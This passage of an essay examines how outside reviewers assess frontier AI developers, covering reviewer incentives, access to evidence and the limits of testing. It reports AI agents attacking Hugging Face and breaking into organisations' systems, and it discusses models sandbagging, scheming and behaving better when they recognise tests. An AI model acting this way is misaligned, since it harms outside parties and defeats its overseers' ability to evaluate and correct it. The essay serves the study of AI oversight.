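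Commey then varied thirteen of the model's inputs in 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Restricted access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

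The discount rate was not among the thirteen inputs, and Commey kept it at 0.35 a year throughout. At that rate, a harm five years away has only about 17% of the weight of an immediate one. A lower rate could favour publication or restriction, depending on which effects last. In one version of the model, a hostile state already has a comparable system, and publication brings a lasting net benefit and a single irreversible loss. If the benefit is 0.1 a year and the loss is 0.5, then at a rate of 0.35 the benefit is worth 0.1 / 0.35, or about 0.29, so restriction is better. At 0.05 the benefit is worth 2, so publication is better. This matches the case with the single loss of 400, where the most far-sighted reviewer approved.

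Besides stating one horizon, a reviewer could work out the horizon at which the decision would change. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes something similar for organisations considering replacing a person's role with AI. It projects several risk scores one, three and five years ahead and records the earliest of these dates at which the decision would reverse. In its example, a role's regulatory risk score is 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year, and the limit is 0.70. The role passes today and after one year but fails after three, when the score reaches 0.77. The organisation may automate the role now, on condition that it reviews the decision within three years.

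The rates of change in this procedure are assumptions. Recording only the earliest reversal can also mislead. For the single loss of 400, a reviewer would learn that the decision changes from approval to refusal when the horizon reaches two years, but not that it changes back to approval when the horizon passes five.

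## How do pay, careers and habit affect a reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who has good evidence and looks decades ahead may still approve a dangerous system because a harsh report would lose them a client or a future job. The best evidence on pay comes from India, where researchers changed who hired and paid factory inspectors and then measured the pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

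The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. A factory normally chooses and pays a private auditor, who reports to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors often charged less than the required measurements would have cost, so they probably did not take some of the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and chose about half of them at random. For these factories they changed four things:

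- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

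Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks on factories under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Such false reports were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system. Factories under the new system then polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies). The dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, improved most.

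Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the result doesn't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues expect each to be weaker alone. Without surprise checks, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for factories and auditors to find new ways to cooperate.

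### Which parts carry over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, since a developer can pay into a fund without choosing who receives the money. Random assignment would stop a developer from picking the most lenient assessor, even if only three organisations could assess a frontier model. But each of the three would assess one in three of the same developer's releases on average, which would give both sides time to build a relationship. In Gujarat, by contrast, 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

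Surprise checks are also more likely to catch a dishonest auditor who does many audits. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 factories a year. If a team invented all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check would be about 96%. For an AI assessor who invented all three of a year's release reviews, the same rate of checking would give a 49% chance. To reach 96%, somebody would have to repeat about two thirds of the assessor's reviews, and each repeat would cost far more than a pollution reading.

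The measurement itself is the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can sample the same chimney and compare the two numbers, but two teams testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may disagree because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A second team could rerun the first team's tests on the same saved model, which would expose invented results but not badly chosen tests.

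Another kind of check needs no agreed measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes what an inspector ought to find and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, this could mean giving an assessor a model with a fault deliberately trained into it. An assessor who missed the fault would look careless, but one who found it might still miss faults that arise naturally.

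Gujarat's regulator could also fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, so factories had a reason to respond to accurate reports. A developer under advisory review does not have that reason.

### Paying reviewers for what they find

If nobody can measure accuracy directly, a government might try to pay reviewers by results. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this for "regulatory markets", a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Under the proposal, the government sets safety targets, and every AI company must hire a licensed private reviewer to show that it meets them.

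In the model, a reviewer first decides whether to invest in expertise. Investing lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 unit and raises the chance of detecting unsafe conduct from zero to 60%. The companies see the reviewer's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the cases that matter most, they do so only if the reviewer has invested.

If the government pays reviewers only a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, reviewers learn not to invest in expertise. Companies behave well in front of a capable reviewer, who then finds nothing and can't recover the cost of the expertise. Once reviewers stop investing, companies become unsafe again. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a capable reviewer still has nobody to catch. A flat fee also fails, because reviewers receive it even if they do no work.

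Bova and colleagues recommend a third scheme, which they call a "vigilant" incentive. The government pays every reviewer, but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the reviewer missed. The table shows the reviewer's profit when the payment is 1.2 units and companies are careful only when the reviewer is capable.

| What the government pays for | Reviewer who invests | Reviewer who does not |
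|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe company caught | −1.0 | 0 |
| Every review | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Every review, unless the reviewer missed a danger | 0.2 | 0 |

The vigilant scheme is the only one of the three that makes it worthwhile for a reviewer to invest in expertise. It works less well if companies take risks regardless of who reviews them. The reviewer then has to catch both competing companies to keep the payment, which happens 36% of the time, so the reviewer expects to lose about 0.57 by investing. A larger payment could offset that loss, but it would also pay for strict review where society would rather let companies take risks.

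The scheme depends on the government eventually discovering what the reviewer missed. For latent harm, this may happen years after the reviewer has been paid. A government that could find every missed danger quickly would have less need for private reviewers. The model leaves out bribery and other kinds of influence, although a company racing for a large prize could offer a reviewer more than the government does. It also assumes 50 reviewers and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is most successful, which is a poor description of frontier AI.

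Review is not always beneficial in the model, either. Bova and colleagues give an illustrative example for language models in which skipping safety work makes development about four times as fast. A regulatory market there mostly slows companies down when society would prefer them to continue. Review becomes much more valuable if the harm to outsiders is large enough, such as a fifth of the benefit of having the technology as soon as possible.

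Reputation can also act as a bounty. Assessors who become well known and win work by exposing unsafe models have a reason to look for dramatic failures, and they may get little credit for years in which developers were careful.

### Future employers

An official on a fixed salary may still hope to work for the applicant one day. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied this incentive at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney could start at $160,000.

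In a study of more than a million patent applications, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners who left for law firms had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other potential employers in the same postal area as the firm that hired them. The patents they granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that some of the extra patents were for weaker inventions.

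Several results make it less likely that examiners favour firms, and later join them, because they share the firms' view of what deserves a patent. The office assigns applications within each speciality more or less at random, so examiners could not choose easy cases from these firms. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also generous to firms near their old universities, where they often ended up working, but examiners who stayed at the office were not. The same figures would appear without a secret bargain if examiners merely avoided annoying possible employers.

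Other studies disagree about how common this is. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention research on American bank examiners that found no sign of such favouritism. Another study found that law firms defending companies against the US financial regulator tended to hire its harsher prosecutors, perhaps because employers who want skill are impressed by officials who are hard to beat.

The pressure could be stronger in AI, because an assessor has few possible employers outside the developers and knows which firms might be hiring. But a developer looking for a safety researcher may want somebody who has found serious faults, at least if that person is discreet. Banning assessors from moving to a developer would remove the temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such rules can keep talented people out of public service, and that officials may work harder when they hope for a better job. Losing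 talented people would be a serious problem in AI, where few can assess a frontier model.

### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

Unlike a patent examiner who hopes to work for an applicant, many of the people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX airliner already worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let Boeing employees judge on its behalf, as "authorised representatives", whether parts of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA approved the MAX in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

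In September 2020 the transport committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. It described how a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of the result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so pressure from the company also affected people it did not employ.

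An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA might therefore have missed the danger even if the representatives had felt no pressure. The United States had also used delegation for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the system in a 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve each representative and introduced penalties for interfering with the representatives' work.

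### Blame for harm and blame for delay

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft and did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months. The delay may have been right, but the agency was now also under a different kind of pressure, because it would have taken the blame for a third crash.

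Reviewers who expect blame for accidents but not for lost benefits reject too much. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could find no case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

Take the earlier example of 100 AI systems, in which a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and a dangerous one does harm of 99. Suppose a reviewer counts all of the harm from approving a dangerous system but only a twentieth of the benefit lost by rejecting a safe one. This reviewer approves a system only if its chance of being dangerous is below 0.05 / 99.05, or about 0.05%. Even the ninety good systems have a 0.1% chance, so the reviewer rejects all 100 and society gains nothing, whereas the developer would have produced a value of 41 by deploying them all. A reviewer who instead counts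 all of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm has the same 9.2% threshold as the developer, and so doesn't correct any of the developer's decisions.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who also studied the agency's deadlines, attributes its caution to concern for its reputation. An approval is hard to reverse, and withdrawing a drug publicly admits a mistake, while a delay rarely produces such clear evidence against the agency. But the agency also pays attention to people waiting for treatment. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that it approved drugs faster for diseases that had wealthy patient organisations or received more press coverage. He later showed, in a theoretical model, that an agency could favour larger and older companies without being controlled by them, so a lenient decision alone does not prove that a company has influenced the reviewer.

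Fear of blame is likely to make a reviewer too strict when harm would be sudden and easy to trace to the approval, and when the people who would have benefited don't know what they are missing. Pressure from the developer is likely to make the reviewer too lenient when harm appears slowly or has many possible causes, because the developer complains about a delay at once. Deadlines add to that pressure. The same reviewer could reject a useful model for fear of a cyberattack and approve another that gradually weakens people's skills.

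Large AI developers are rich and attract a lot of publicity, so people are likely to notice what is lost when their products are delayed. Reviewers are therefore more likely to be lenient at first with them than with a small company whose product is unfamiliar. A disaster caused by an approved model could quickly reverse that leniency, as the second crash did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Approving from habit

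A reviewer with no financial interest may also become less careful after approving many similar things. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this among volunteers and professionals who review code written by AI agents. On the website GitHub, an agent proposes a change to a program and a person approves it, asks for corrections or only comments. The study covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten proposals.

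| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, first and second half of each person's reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approval rate, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Typical time until the review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

About 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve AI-written changes, and 28% became less likely. In the same projects, however, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, by which time reviewers approved AI-written changes about 10 percentage points more often.

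Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers also wrote fewer comments. But they did not measure whether the code had improved, and developers updated all the main agents during the period. A reviewer who approves a change also has less to comment on, so fewer comments do not necessarily mean less careful reading. The longer times probably reflect a growing queue of proposals.

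Reviewing a frontier model is very different from approving dozens of small code changes, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often an AI reviewer would make mistakes. But reviewers in both fields may respond similarly to a run of good results. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a reviewer would have about a 61% chance of approving 50 releases without one. That record would feel reassuring, but it would be weak evidence that the reviewer could relax. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having somebody else check long runs of approvals. Rotation would be difficult in AI while so few people can do the work.

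### Assessors who need access more than money

METR is a non-profit that depends on donations. In 2024 it received a grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had under the old system. Relying on donations may introduce a weaker one, since donors who worry about AI may prefer to support organisations that find reasons to worry.

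METR can work without a developer's money but needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed METR a limited investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, describes friction inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little.

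In a separate trial, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but told its employees not to share certain information, including the designs of its models.

Developers have a legitimate reason for such limits, because a leaked design could help a competitor. But the developer also decides what counts as secret and controls the next round of access, so an assessor has a reason to avoid conflict even though it receives no fee. A conflict can also hurt the developer. Sam Altman had publicly promised in September to give outside evaluators more access, so breaking with METR would have been embarrassing.

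### The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside assessor also depends on people inside the company to explain its records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post by Korbak, who wrote that the only reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what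 its agents think. Balesni said managers had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the company had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported this immediately.

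OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the decision. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside group.

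The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September the news site *The Information* had published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had contracted for its Hugging Face investigation and later hired. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information. OpenAI objected to the researchers using the messaging app Signal to talk to him, but says this was not its only reason for dismissing them. Korbak says he also used OpenAI's own messaging system and that Signal's disappearing messages are an ordinary security precaution.

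Neither side has published evidence that would settle why OpenAI dismissed them. The company may have had good grounds that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets, but an employer with a bad motive could give the same explanation. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear he describes would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted properly, because its remaining staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how employees may communicate with auditors. Such rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to prove a real breach.

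*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have had nothing to add, but an assessor that wants future access also has a reason not to take sides.

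## What can a reviewer find out before release?

Before a release, a reviewer depends on the developer for almost all the evidence. Outsiders can't run a model that exists only on the developer's computers, and they can read test results, logs and staff objections only if the developer shares them.

### Who holds the evidence

| What the reviewer needs to know | Where the evidence is | Who controls it before release |
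|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Test results, and the system itself | The developer, which can lend the system to outside testers |
| How it behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it | Records of training and internal use | The developer |
| Whether the safeguards work | Filters, monitoring software and records of their failures | The developer |
| Who will use it, and with what permissions | Release plans and contracts | The developer, and later its customers |
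| What the developer's own staff doubt | Drafts, messages and conversations | Managers and individual employees |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a reviewer might examine into four kinds of information. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, describes how the company puts those intentions into practice. Operational information comes from interviews and outside enquiries about what people actually do, and technical information comes from code and monitoring systems. An organisation chart is easy to share and can show that a company has a safety committee, but a reviewer has to read the minutes or talk to staff to learn whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

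Sometimes the developer doesn't have the evidence either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months. The company had not noticed it, so a reviewer who asked about the filters during that time would probably have received a sincere but wrong answer.

An outside reviewer's request for material can improve the evidence before the reviewer has read any of it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic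 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on tests related to these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of them. This argument does not require proof that the model has good aims, which would be harder to provide.

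Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, examined this argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on the published case and on DeepMind's public safety framework and model card. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

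The team used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. Reviewers using this method break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and look for every "defeater", a doubt that could overturn the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The group then checked the case's scope and logic, sketched the system it seemed to assume, worked out how that system could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case did not justify deployment. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case for their own product tend to look for confirmation.

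Many of the gaps the reviewers found concern what the case covers. They could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a few DeepMind teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. The case also did not specify what would make it invalid, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes are missing.

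The claim that a model would need exceptional stealth has a more serious gap. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues found that this comparison rested on intuition, without worked examples or formal analysis. They gave two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

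The CrowdStrike example shows that one accepted change can do severe harm. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a model would need to get a deliberately harmful change accepted. But a safety case has to support its own premises, and this premise was central to DeepMind's argument.

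The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. In other counter-cases, the reviewers argued that people may be unable to oversee a system that works faster than people can read, and that testing a product is not enough, since safety assurance in aviation and nuclear power also covers the organisation and its working methods. They also described ways harm could occur that the case did not address. For example, staff who relied too much on one model might let safety checks weaken, which could allow a later model to do damage.

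Barrett and colleagues recommend that a reviewer obtain a precise claim, the decision it supports, a description of the system and its surroundings, the developer's hazard analysis, and the conditions under which the case expires. Reviewers should assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment. Developers should disclose when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. Closer contact with the developer could also save time. It could have allowed Barrett's team to reject the case early and ask for the missing material instead of reconstructing it.

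The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. DeepMind may have had some of the missing documents, and the team applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. DeepMind was open to this criticism because it had published its tests and an unusually clear argument. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews could discourage developers from publishing, since publishing gives critics material to examine.

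### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed a developer's argument with access to some private material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from models the company had by 15 July. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with unintended aims does harm while doing important work. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It rated the risk of catastrophe "low", up from "very low" in February. It also listed reasons it might be wrong. Its models might be better at covert action, or recognise tests more often, than it believed, and dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grew.

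*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

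Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to read, so they could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't search for evidence it had missed. Their agreement therefore depends on the report being reasonably complete, and the overlooked filters and transcripts are good reasons not to assume that it was.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development. It received the private report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged that the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered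 the February edition, was more critical and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of "very low".

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

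On the same day, METR published a broader study of this acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it could or could not discuss. The public could therefore read only part of this study, which used the most evidence, although it could read all of the October review, which used the least.

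### Why a clean test can mislead

A reviewer who can test the model directly relies less on the developer's account of it. But a test that finds no problems may have been too small. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of tasks. A reviewer who runs 300 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is one in a million, the reviewer would need to run about three million tasks for the same chance. A product with a million users might perform that many in a day.

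A larger test doesn't help if its tasks differ from real ones. Users may connect a model to tools, leave it running for days or let it build up a memory, and it may then do things it never did in a short test. This is why Barrett and colleagues accepted DeepMind's tests as evidence about the tested tasks but were much less convinced by them as evidence about real use.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only 1% of test tasks. A reviewer who runs 100 tasks has about a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with about 0.003% if the model couldn't recognise tests.

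OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this finding and concludes that later Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, because a model can show more signs of recognition without recognising every test. A model that recognises a test also need not behave differently. Still, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence as recognition becomes more common. Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company are useful partly because the model has less reason to suspect that this work is a test.

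Tests of ability also become less useful when models solve every task, because the results can't show whether one model is far more capable than another, or how close either is to a dangerous level. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before.

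Without a test that still distinguishes between models, a reviewer must use less direct measures, which can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives two from METR's study. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined measure of capability had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures need not agree, because the first measures progress in the models and the second measures how people think their own work has changed. But a reviewer who relied only on the employees' estimates would think the models were improving much faster.

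### False results and what employees hold back

Some reviewers examine the developer's conduct instead of the model. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework is good enough. A developer can pass a compliance review by following a weak framework, and the result may give the public a false sense of security.

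Homewood and colleagues also warn that a compliance review can be wrong. If it wrongly finds a breach, it damages the company's reputation, and if it misses one, it reassures people who should be worried. Some commitments are also difficult to measure. For example, the company and the reviewer may interpret "adequate safeguards" differently.

The more commitments a framework contains, the more likely a reviewer is to raise a false alarm. Suppose a company complies with all 50 of its commitments, and a reviewer judges each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance of at least one false finding of a breach is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only five key commitments could delay a release, the chance of a wrongful delay would be about 23%. Even in their most comprehensive approach, Homewood and colleagues suggest delaying certain actions only until the company complies in key areas.

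Employees know about problems that are never written down, but they may censor themselves in interviews. They may fear that a manager will recognise them from an anonymous remark, or may not know whether an answer would reveal a trade secret. The three dismissals at OpenAI probably made such fears stronger there, whatever the company's reasons. But Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management.

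Companies also have good reasons to control what reviewers see. A study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Homewood and colleagues suggest measures such as recording which files a reviewer opens. That would deter theft, but if managers could read the record during the review, they would learn what the reviewer suspected.

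### Building time and checking time

Even with full access, a reviewer needs time to understand what the evidence means. Engineers at OpenAI had every internal record available when they saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside team with one week before a release might have seen the same traffic and dismissed it.

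*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of AI system. Building time runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Checking time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed before it began. The paper uses "check" instead of "understand" because a review with a fixed list of tasks can end, while nobody may ever fully understand the system.

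A review can be out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic's August report covered models it had by 15 July, and METR's reviews of the two sections came out 97 and 113 days after that date. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's working time, spread over three months. Six people working full time could have put in the same hours in under three weeks, but Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a shorter review would work as well.

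Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for important uncertainties, incidents and changes in capability that nobody has properly assessed before the developer starts training or deploying the next generation. Suppose a developer releases a new generation every six months, each raises 12 serious questions, and reviewers can answer eight in that time. After five generations, or two and a half years, 20 questions remain unanswered. If the developer releases a generation every three months instead and the reviewers work no faster, they answer only four questions per generation, and 40 remain unanswered after five generations, or 15 months.

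Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure safety. A review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent", and they see no reason why checking must take less time than training. A growing gap between the two figures is a warning that review may not be keeping up. They therefore want each developer to announce in advance what it must finish before its next major step. This might include certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and an answer to each important question or an explicit decision to accept the uncertainty.

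Developers could manipulate the figures by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to eventually keep both clocks and the original records. Until then, a developer could keep them itself and publish its definitions. A count of unanswered questions would still be a poor guide, because one question about whether a model can escape its controls matters more than twenty about minor faults. The proposal is most useful if the developer publishes the actual questions.

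### How much would deeper access solve?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defends the redactions by arguing that the missing details could help other developers go faster.

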